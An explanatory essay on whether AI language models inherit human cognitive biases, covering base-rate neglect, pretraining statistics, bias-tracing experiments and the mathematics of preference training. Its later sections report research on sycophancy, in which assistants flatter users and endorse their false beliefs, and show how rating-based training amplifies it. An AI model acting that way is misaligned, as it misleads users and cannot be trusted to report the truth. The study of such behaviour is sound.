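# Whether an AI could inherit human cognitive biases and evolved flaws if it is built before human cognition is understood

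## The worry and the terms it needs

People make predictable errors in reasoning and have motives shaped by natural selection. Today's AI systems learn mostly from text that people wrote and answers that people preferred. This raises the questions of whether these systems take on human errors and motives, and whether that makes it unwise to build advanced AI before anyone understands human thinking well.

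A puzzle illustrates the kind of error at issue. Pyotr is shy, unsociable and neat, and he likes order and system. Is he more likely to be a librarian or a security guard? People tend to say librarian, although far more men work as guards. Researchers at Perm Polytechnic, a Russian university, gave the puzzle to two groups of people, one trained in statistics and one not, and to four chatbots (ChatGPT, YaGPT, GigaChat and DeepSeek). According to Gazeta.Ru, all four chatbots chose librarian and justified the choice by listing traits that suit quiet work among books.

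To see why that is the wrong bet, suppose a city has 2,000 male guards and 100 male librarians, and the description fits 10% of the guards and 60% of the librarians. It then fits 200 guards and 60 librarians, so the probability that Pyotr is a guard is about 77%. In general, the odds after reading the description equal the odds before reading it times the ratio of how often it fits each group. Here the starting odds for librarian are 1 to 20 and the ratio is 6, so the final odds are 0.3 to 1. People who answer "librarian" use the ratio but forget the starting odds, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

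The chatbot result is weak evidence. Gazeta.Ru's account comes from the university's press office and gives no number of trials. The puzzle also comes from famous experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, so a chatbot may be repeating a textbook discussion. And in Gazeta.Ru's wording, the question is which profession *suits* Pyotr better, to which librarian may well be the right answer.

### Four claims

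The worry that grows out of cases like this one runs together four claims:

1. Human thinking has systematic flaws.
2. Training a machine on what people produce, or copying a human mind, passes those flaws on.
3. We understand cognition too poorly to find the flaws and remove them.
4. A capable machine with those flaws is dangerous.

Each can fail while the others stand. The first is probably the safest, though some psychologists hold that many textbook biases are sensible responses to the problems people really face. The second could be true of some flaws and false of others. A habit that shows up in writing has an obvious way into a machine that learns from writing; a rush of adrenaline doesn't. (Copying is a separate road. It would mean brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour.)

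The third claim is the reason the worry is about AI built before human cognition is understood. It is weaker than it looks, because people can find a flaw without being able to explain it. Anyone who knows how many guards there are can catch the Pyotr error in a chatbot, and can check whether a fix worked, without a theory of why people make the error. But they can't catch a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, and a better understanding of human cognition would help with that.

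The fourth claim could be false because the flaws might be mild, or because human-like flaws might make a machine easier to predict than alien ones would. A machine could also be dangerous even if the other three claims were false, since one free of every human bias could still do great harm if its makers gave it a bad goal. So someone can accept that chatbots pick up human biases and still see no reason to wait until human psychology is understood, or can want to wait for a different reason.

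### Bias, noise, prejudice and drive

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, in the same direction across people or trials. The standard has to be stated because whether a judgement is biased depends on it. For Pyotr, the standard is probability theory together with the number of guards. If the question were instead which job would suit him, that standard would no longer apply, so there would be no bias.

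*Noise* is error that varies from one judgement to the next. If four people guess the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase at 17, 19, 21 and 23 kilograms, their errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If four others guess 23, 24, 24 and 25, their average is 4 kilograms too high. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of judgements into the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the noise. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the noise term by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. This makes bias the more serious fault in a widely used machine. A chatbot with millions of users is something like a single judge whom everybody consults, and asking the same judge again doesn't remove the judge's bias.

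*Social prejudice* is a bias about groups of people. For example, a recruiter might score the same CV lower when the name sounds foreign. The standard here is often fairness, which can conflict with accuracy. In the Pyotr puzzle, ignoring how many men do each job counts as an error. But a recruiter who rejected a man for a library job because few men are librarians would be using that base rate, and most of us would call it discrimination. Alexander Alekseev of Perm Polytechnic described the engineering version of this conflict to Gazeta.Ru. Developers balance their data by sex and age to prevent discrimination, but this also distorts the data by smoothing away real statistical differences.

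An *evolved drive* is a motive or emotion that humans have because of natural selection, such as fear of death, status-seeking or loyalty to one's group. Someone who chases another car for miles because it cut him off is acting on a desire to get even, not making a reasoning error. Drives can distort judgement, and some biases may exist because they served a drive, but a machine could have a bias without the drive, or a drive without the bias.

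A machine's bias is *inherited* if the machine has it because it learned from people or because someone copied it from them. Machines also have biases that come from their own design or training, and the two kinds can produce similar behavior.

### How a language model learns

The AI systems in question are mostly *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict text. They are trained in stages, and human flaws can enter at each stage in a different way.

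*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text from a vast, mostly human-written collection and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that penalty. If eighty of every hundred writers who describe a man like Pyotr make him a librarian, the network gets the lowest average penalty by giving "librarian" a probability of 80%, regardless of how many such men are librarians in reality. Pretraining therefore rewards the network for matching what people write, and favours true statements only to the extent that people write them.

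The training after that, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is called *post-training*, and a large part of it is *preference training*. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score high. If raters are biased toward confident answers, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher, and the language model will be rewarded for confidence.

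In *training on checkable tasks*, a program rather than a person decides whether the model's answer is right. It compares a sum with the known result, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and rewards success. Pyotr's case could be such a task if the numbers of guards and librarians were filled in, and a model that neglected the base rate would then lose reward. This training could correct inherited errors, but only on questions that a program can mark, which excludes tasks like writing a letter of condolence. People also choose the tasks, and the model starts this stage with everything it absorbed in pretraining. It can also learn new faults, such as passing the tests without doing the job.

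### How the question changed

Early writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) mostly expected that AI would not inherit human flaws. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed freedom from human failings among the advantages of a designed mind. In his central example, a human who is punched on the nose feels a rush of adrenaline and clenches his fists before he has thought about it. An AI might work out that hitting back deters attackers, but it would feel no urge to do so, because such an instinct is a complex mechanism that natural selection took ages to assemble and that would not appear in source code by accident.

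Yudkowsky made the same argument about self-serving belief. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that she wants the perks, and another modestly promises to do as well as anybody. The third lies about her superior talents to an audience that has evolved to spot liars. The fourth sincerely overrates himself, and he wins the supporters because he can make grand promises with an honest face. Over many generations, selection favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind without that history is as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in its own favour. Even breeding AIs by artificial evolution wouldn't recreate the bias unless the breeder also supplied rivalry, opportunities to lie, and something like a face that reveals what its owner believes.

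In a footnote, Yudkowsky grants that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature, and adds that a system so blind to context might just as well strangle the attacker or burst into tears. He treated this as a side issue, but it fairly describes the route that later came to matter most, in which an AI picks up human behavior from human writing.

Yudkowsky (2006) generalised the argument in a draft chapter later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so a complex adaptation has to be nearly universal within a species before it is any use. Humans therefore share one mental design and easily assume that all minds work the same way. The space of possible minds is enormous, and two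 AI designs might differ from each other more than a person does from a petunia.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that we can't tell whether something neglects base rates from the bare fact that it is an AI. Where a particular training method lands in that enormous space is a separate question, and rewarding a network for predicting human writing pushes the network toward the human corner, at least in outward behaviour.

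The chapter also contains an early version of the third and fourth claims. Yudkowsky contrasts engineers, who can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons because they choose designs they can calculate, with alchemists, who had only hopes. He feared that AI researchers would accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole, and wrongly believe that the result would be friendly. His concern was that researchers wouldn't understand the machine. The worry about inherited flaws adds that we don't understand people, and it isn't obvious how much that would matter to someone who did understand the machine.

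Once programs learned from human text, researchers could measure the biases they inherited. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied GloVe, a purely statistical program that learns from text on the web. Such programs produce word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of, typically, 300 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together. Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and colleagues measured the distance between words instead of reaction time and found the same pattern for flowers and insects, and also for race and gender. Some of the associations were accurate, such as those that tracked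 how many women work in a given career.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan gave their draft a bolder title, claiming that the semantics "necessarily contain human biases", and one of them concluded in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that AI would inevitably absorb those biases. The published title uses "human-like" and drops "necessarily". This weaker claim is about as much as the evidence supported, since GloVe maps words and doesn't make decisions. In the preprint, Caliskan et al. (2016) also raised the possibility that mere exposure to everyday language accounts for these biases in people. If so, some human flaws pass from person to person in much the same way as from person to machine, and evolution has less to do with them than one might think.

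These were associations, though, closer to social prejudice than to the Pyotr error. For some years afterwards, researchers studied race, gender and religion in language models intensively but hardly tested for cognitive biases. One early attempt, on five small models of the GPT and GPT-2 generation, shows how easily such a test can mislead. It used a classic problem in which people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as likelier than plain "bank teller", though it can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The models preferred the plain option, so they seemed to do better than people. Then the tester swapped the order of the options and found that the models had been picking whichever came first.

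Psychologists have since taken up the subject. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin, to see whether its stated attitude to him would then shift. People's attitudes shift after such an exercise, an effect known as cognitive dissonance, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. Similar behaviour does not establish that the cause is the same.

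Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) come close to stating the full worry in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They argue that language models reproduce human prejudices and reasoning errors, often in exaggerated form, and that preference training teaches a model to *state* the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. The paper is a commentary on their own and other people's experiments and has no new data. Lehr owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

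Some of the findings that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite don't fit simple inheritance from humans. Language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which is hard to trace to anything humans wrote. In simulated selection tasks, they have also developed biases about social groups that the experimenters made up. If those findings hold, cleaning human flaws out of the training data would not be enough. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead want a public register of biases, filled using the indirect tests that psychologists developed to catch people whose decisions don't match their professed opinions. These tests work without a finished theory of cognition. On the third claim, then, they take a middle position. They think researchers can start finding biases now, but they don't expect any simple method to remove them.

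## How predicting human text passes on human errors

Suppose a network learns to match text in which, of every hundred writers who name the continent with the world's largest desert, 40 write Antarctica and 60 write Africa. Antarctica is correct, because so little snow falls there that geographers count the ice sheet as a desert. Many people say Africa because they think of the Sahara.

If the network gives these answers the probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, its average penalty, called the *cross-entropy*, is −0.4 ln *q*₁ − 0.6 ln *q*₂. With probabilities of 40% and 60%, this is 0.67. A network that put 90% on Antarctica would be closer to the truth, but its cross-entropy would be 1.42. In general, if the answers have frequencies *p* in the text and the network gives them probabilities *q*, the cross-entropy is an amount that depends only on the text, plus the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the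 answers. That sum is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every answer, right or wrong.

A real network never predicts human text perfectly. Its size is limited, and most questions appear in its training text in many wordings or hardly at all, so it has to generalise from similar passages. Training still pushes it towards reproducing the errors people make in that text.

Developers then choose how to turn probabilities into an answer. If they sample from the probabilities, the answer is Africa 60% of the time, and if they always take the most likely answer, it is Africa every time. A setting called *temperature*, or *T*, covers the range in between. Developers usually apply it by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one, so *T* = 1 changes nothing and a *T* near zero almost always yields the most likely answer. At *T* =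 0.5, the chance of Africa is 0.36/(0.16 + 0.36), or 69%.

Now suppose the 60 mistaken writers are split evenly, with ten naming each of the six other continents. Random sampling still gives a wrong answer 60% of the time. But Antarctica is now the most likely answer, at 40%, so always choosing the most likely answer gives the right one every time. At *T* = 0.5, Antarctica comes out 73% of the time. Most of the writers are still wrong, but their errors are spread over six answers, so no wrong answer is as common as the right one.

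Random errors in the text cancel out, but a bias that enough writers share survives and can grow. If 60% of people give a biased answer, a model that learns from them and always gives its most likely answer will give the biased one every time. This may partly explain why language models exaggerate some human biases, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they do.

### Outplaying the teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether scattered mistakes cancel out. They first proved that plain imitation can't outperform the best player imitated. If every player contributes equally to every position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 picks each move as often as the players do on average. Its average result therefore equals theirs, so at least one player must do as well or better. To outperform all of them, the imitator needs a lower temperature, which works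 like a majority vote among the players.

They then trained small networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site, written as strings of moves, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. The first network learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. When sampled at a temperature close to zero, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

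Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players make different blunders, so the blunder is rarely the most common move.

As for the network that failed to improve on its teachers, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. When they measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, the games of the stronger group did show less variety. If their explanation is right, many of the mistakes left at that level are ones that players share, which no vote can remove. They could only measure positions that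 occurred often, though, mostly near the beginning and end of games. (They describe their result as removing "diverse human biases and errors", but a fault that differs from player to player is noise in the sense used here.)

A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced chess players with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made errors independently of the others. A network trained on the writings of 100 such experts still got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer.

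Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a vote won't always help. Their remedy relies on experts writing more about their subject than other people do. Suppose only 20 people in a hundred know the answer is Antarctica, but each of them writes six passages on deserts for every one written by anyone else. The text then holds 120 passages with the right answer and 80 with a wrong one, so the right answer wins even if everyone else says Africa. In simulations where each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, the network came close to perfect accuracy once there were enough experts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the simulated experts seem to have drawn their false beliefs independently, so the text may have contained no widely shared misconception for the right answers to outnumber.

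The condition also fails for some subjects. Astrologers, for example, write more about astrology than astronomers do. For biases like base-rate neglect, it is hard to say who the experts would be. Statisticians write textbooks about base rates, but most passages in which someone guesses a stranger's job come from people who aren't thinking about statistics.

A network might still avoid a shared mistake by combining facts that no single writer combined. If one author defines a desert by how little rain and snow it gets, and another reports how little snow falls in Antarctica, a network could conclude that Antarctica is a desert, even if everyone who addresses the question directly says it isn't. Abreu and colleagues tested two-step questions like this on a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it wrote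 out the intermediate step. Shortcuts based on which names occur together scored 20%. But the experts in this experiment never wrote anything false, so the results don't show whether a model would choose a derived answer over a popular wrong one.

### Predicting a mistake without making it

The network's input also includes any text before the question, which the example has so far left out. Suppose the 40 correct answers all appear in climatology texts and the 60 wrong ones in travel blogs. A network that ignores the source can't get its average penalty below 0.67, while one that identifies the source from that text can get it close to zero. Training thus rewards a network for representing the right answer, the popular wrong answer, and the signs of which one a writer is about to give.

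Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the main argument against expecting a language model to think like the people it learned from. He compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his errors and reproduce them on stage, without being as error-prone as he is. Some text is also harder to predict than it was to write. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers record what happened, which their writers often couldn't have predicted. Yudkowsky concludes that because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, it would be surprising if a network did it by thinking the way humans do.

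Records of results also matter for biases that experts share. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. But human text contains both the plans and later reports of how the projects went. A good predictor would expect an optimistic date in the plan for a bridge and a delay in the newspaper story five years later. It would have learned both the bias and the information needed to correct it.

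Critics commenting on Yudkowsky's post accepted that the prediction task keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. They objected to drawing conclusions about the network from the difficulty of the task. Predicting all text perfectly is harder than being a human, but no network predicts perfectly, and the difficulty of a perfect score doesn't show how a limited network gets its score. One commenter complained that the title makes a claim about what these networks are, while the argument is about what developers train them to do.

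I think a prediction task can be hard and still leave this gap open. If "shy and neat, so a librarian" predicts most writers well, a network may gain very little from also working out the number of security guards, and may never learn to. A prediction task also doesn't force a learner to think in an inhuman way. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares language-model training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input.

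If the theory the essay draws on is right, people acquired both good reasoning and base-rate neglect while learning to predict, so the prediction task alone doesn't determine how the learner thinks.

### Which answer comes out

If a network represents both the right answer and the popular one, which one it gives after pretraining alone depends on the surrounding text. It would tend to answer Antarctica to a question laid out like a climatology exam, but Africa if the same question appeared in a chatty travel blog. When asked for help with a project, it might give an optimistic schedule if the request reads like the start of a plan, and a realistic one if it reads like a review of past projects.

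Post-training then changes these probabilities. If developers train the network on examples in which the assistant answers like a well-informed source, "Antarctica" becomes likelier across many wordings of the question. If the people rating the answers believe the correct answer is the Sahara, "Sahara" can become likelier instead. Temperature still matters, but it now acts on the changed probabilities rather than the frequencies in the original text.

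TruthfulQA, a set of test questions from 2021, was an early attempt to measure the problem. Many people answer its questions wrongly because of a popular misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory. The paper calls the resulting model errors *imitative falsehoods* and reports that the larger models of the time generally made more of them. The cross-entropy argument predicts this result if a larger model is simply better at matching what people write.

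Researchers have since shown that several post-training methods, including preference training, reduce falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). This fits the actress comparison fairly well, because post-training uses far less text than pretraining and so probably works more by selecting among answers the network already represents than by teaching thousands of corrections one at a time. High scores on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret, because the questions have been public for years and later models may have been trained on the answers.

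This success may not carry over to biases that nobody has noticed or that experts share. A misconception gets onto such a list because somebody has noticed it, and the correct answer is usually in an encyclopaedia. If a bias also runs through expert writing, no kind of source reliably gives the unbiased answer, and post-training has much less to select from. The network would then have to get the answer from records of what happened, or work it out.

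### Tracing biases to a stage of training

The argument so far is that pretraining can pass on biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested experimentally whether pretraining is their main source. Earlier work had pointed to *instruction tuning*, a form of post-training in which the model learns from example requests paired with answers, because models often showed stronger biases afterwards.

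The study used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data. OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over a thousand language tasks. The models were useful to compare because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. One test measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. After their original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on one version of this test and OLMo scored −0.32.

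Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to one designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a new testing protocol. The neutral version asks only for the share. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model answers 50% to the first and 60% to the second, the score is the difference divided by the larger answer, or about 0.17. A positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people, and a negative score means it is biased in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases, 30 of them with a thousand test cases each.

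The experiment repeated the instruction tuning three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, to see how much of the result was chance. Some biases barely changed between runs, but others changed a lot. OLMo's preference for the status quo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs on the same data. Averaged over the three runs, the scores correlated moderately with those of the original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A bias score from a single trained model may therefore reflect chance as well as the training data.

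Then they swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If instruction data were the main source of biases, models tuned on the same data should resemble each other. If pretraining were the main source, the two versions of each model should resemble each other. The belief-bias results clearly fit the second pattern. OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

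Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and testing whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. A model's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average across models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014.

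Pretraining had the larger effect, but its score of 0.104 is low. Models that shared their pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared instruction data. Using the results for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias narrowed the gap to 0.066 against 0.034 and made the effect of instruction data statistically significant as well. Some individual biases also went against the trend. T5's tendency to seek information that couldn't affect its decision averaged 0.45 after training on Flan and 0.04 after training on Tulu-2. It is fair to say that pretraining matters more, but the paper's statement that models "overwhelmingly" retain their pretraining biases is too strong.

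The instruction tuning was also lighter than the original. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original T5 model tuned on Flan had scored 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for favouring the status quo, while their versions averaged 0.19 on both. The lighter tuning may therefore have understated how much instruction data can affect bias. Their second comparison partly addresses this concern, because it used six models that other groups had fully tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and these also grouped better by pretraining than by instruction data.

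The experiment can trace biases to the pretrained model, but it doesn't show that they came from human writing, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as text, and nobody trained a model from scratch to separate these factors. If both models had simply copied people, they should lean the same way on belief bias, but they lean in opposite directions. The biases were also mostly invisible before tuning. On the same belief-bias test, the untuned T5 scored −0.03 and the untuned OLMo 0.04. Itzhak and colleagues infer that tuning brought out a bias that was already there. Pretraining might instead shape how a model reacts to tuning, without producing the bias itself.

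These models are all small and old by current standards, and the experiment did not test training on tasks with checkable answers. It is still the most direct evidence available on where these biases arise, and it suggests that replacing one set of example answers with another won't reliably remove the biases.

### Human-looking errors with other causes

Some errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. People bluff in exams in much the same way, but the model didn't necessarily learn to do this from human bluffing.

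"Why Language Models Hallucinate" turns any language model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. It proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are small in cases such as birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance on it, and a model that names a date will almost always be wrong. By a related argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Errors in the text would add to that rate.

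Network design is another source of bias. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) attribute cognitive biases in language models to the pretraining data, the architecture, and training on ratings from people who are biased themselves. Their example of an architectural cause is *causal masking*, a rule that lets each position in the text draw only on earlier positions. If a prompt lists two options, the network processes the first without access to the second but can use the first when it processes the second, whatever text it was trained on. In a prompt of 100 pieces, information from the first piece can reach all 100 positions, while information from the last can reach only one.

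People are also sensitive to order, so a model that tends to pick the first option on a list can look as if it inherited a human habit, whether or not it did. The small GPT models that picked whichever answer came first in the bank-teller problem may have been showing this kind of order effect. The same caution applies to memory. Song and colleagues report that language models are much more prone than people to *proactive interference*, in which earlier information interferes with recalling a later update. Human writing seems an unlikely source of this problem, since a writer who forgets the latest figure can look it up before publishing. Some researchers attribute it to how the network's attention spreads over a complicated prompt.

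Swapping the order of two options can show an order effect but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers could train networks of the same design on artificial text in which order carries no information. If these networks still preferred the first option, the preference would have to come from the design or the training procedure. Researchers could also train different designs on the same human text and see which biases all of them share. Itzhak and colleagues' comparison of OLMo and T5 changed both the text and the design, so it can't separate their effects.

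## How human ratings add further biases

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people like, so it can pass on biases that rarely show up in what people write. For example, people who enjoy praise can teach an assistant to flatter by picking the flattering answer a little more often than the plain one, even if they never write flattering text.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

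Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. The assistant could reply with a list of suggestions, or with the same list preceded by a line calling the story gripping. The two replies are equally useful, and before preference training the assistant gives each half the time. Raters who compare them choose the flattering one 62% of the time.

The developers first fit a reward model to such comparisons. Under the usual formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.5 and 3 fit the comparisons as well as 0.5 and 0.

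They then train the assistant to score well while staying near its starting point, because a model that chases the score without limit can drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the average of ln(trained probability/starting probability) over the answers the trained model gives, and λ is a number the developers choose. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The difference in reward between any two answers therefore equals λ times the difference in their log ratios, which gives

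trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward/λ), normalised so that all the probabilities add up to one.

With λ = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.5 becomes 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the assistant gives about 148 flattering replies for every plain one, or about 99% of the total. With λ = 0.25, the factor is e², about 7.4, and the share is 88%. The assistant reproduces the raters' split of 62 to 38 only at λ = 1. In effect, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/λ, much as a low temperature does to a text predictor's probabilities. The result is the same whether 62% of raters always want flattery or every rater wants it 62% of the time.

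The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters perfectly and that training reaches the optimum, neither of which is quite true in practice. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving λ. The most important assumption is that the replies are equally good. If the plain reply were better by enough to earn an extra point of reward, the same λ of 0.1 would reduce the flattering reply's share to under 1%. Preference training amplifies good judgement as readily as bad, so a small bias does the most harm when raters see little other difference between the replies.

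### Agreeing with the user

The most studied bias of this kind is *sycophancy*, in which an assistant endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing comparison data, that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

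In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on ratings makes sycophancy worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above.) Before preference training, some of the answers a model would give to a mistaken user agree with the user, and others correct the user. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/λ) than the correcting ones, where a larger λ means that training changes the model less. When λ is large, comparing the average rewards is enough.

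To see how often real reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions from public tests and added a false belief. In some prompts the user said something like "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

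They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, writing more answers made the winner more likely to agree with the user. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the ratings favoured the truth, and writing more answers made the winner more likely to correct the mistake. These figures describe reward models rather than assistants in use. The 128 answers came from a model told either to agree or to correct the mistake, so they may not resemble what it would say without those instructions.

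Average rewards can hide a problem that appears only under strong training. Suppose a model corrects the user half the time and otherwise picks at random among ten ways of agreeing. Raters slightly prefer nine of these to the correction, by 55% to 45%, but they find the tenth grovelling and choose it over the correction only 5% of the time. The tenth answer lowers the average reward for agreeing below the reward for correcting. Under weak training (λ = 10), agreement falls from 50% to 49.8%. Under strong training (λ = 0.1), it rises to 87%, because the model drops the grovelling answer and keeps the nine milder ones. Developers who test only for blatant flattery could mistake this for an improvement.

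Training shifts a model less if it starts out confident. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes if the model hardly ever agreed with the mistake before training, but how rare that agreement must be depends on λ. In the short-story example, an assistant that flattered 1% of the time before training would do so about 7% of the time afterward with λ = 0.25, but 60% of the time with λ = 0.1.

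Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some raters reward agreement because they find it kinder to the user, and others because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up button.

People like to hear that they are right, and an assistant trained on their ratings learns to tell them so. This sycophancy is an odd kind of inheritance, because the assistant learns to satisfy the raters' bias rather than to share it.

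### Familiar wording and the loss of variety

Raters' preference for familiar text has a more direct effect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text as truer when it is easy to read. It models the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the pretrained model. If α is positive, raters give extra credit to answers that were already likely under the pretrained model.

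The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. α was 0.57 when one pretrained model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when another did. This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference is a mistake. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clumsy text is also improbable, so raters may have preferred the more probable answers because they were clearer.

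If α does measure a bias, its consequence follows from the formula for the optimum. The trained probability becomes proportional to the starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/λ, times exp(quality/λ). Say a model knows five equally good jokes about coffee, and tells one of them 40% of the time and each of the others 15%. If α is twice λ, the power is 3, and the favourite's share rises to 83%. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, because they rest on the average probability per piece of text and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

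This effect is mathematically the same as lowering the temperature, so sampling at temperature 3 would restore the original spread of jokes. It would also divide the log-odds between good and bad answers by three, undoing some of the improvement from preference training.

Zhang and colleagues saw this loss of variety when they repeatedly asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three of the results opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. The researchers also measured how much poems written by one family of open models differed in meaning at different stages of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training.

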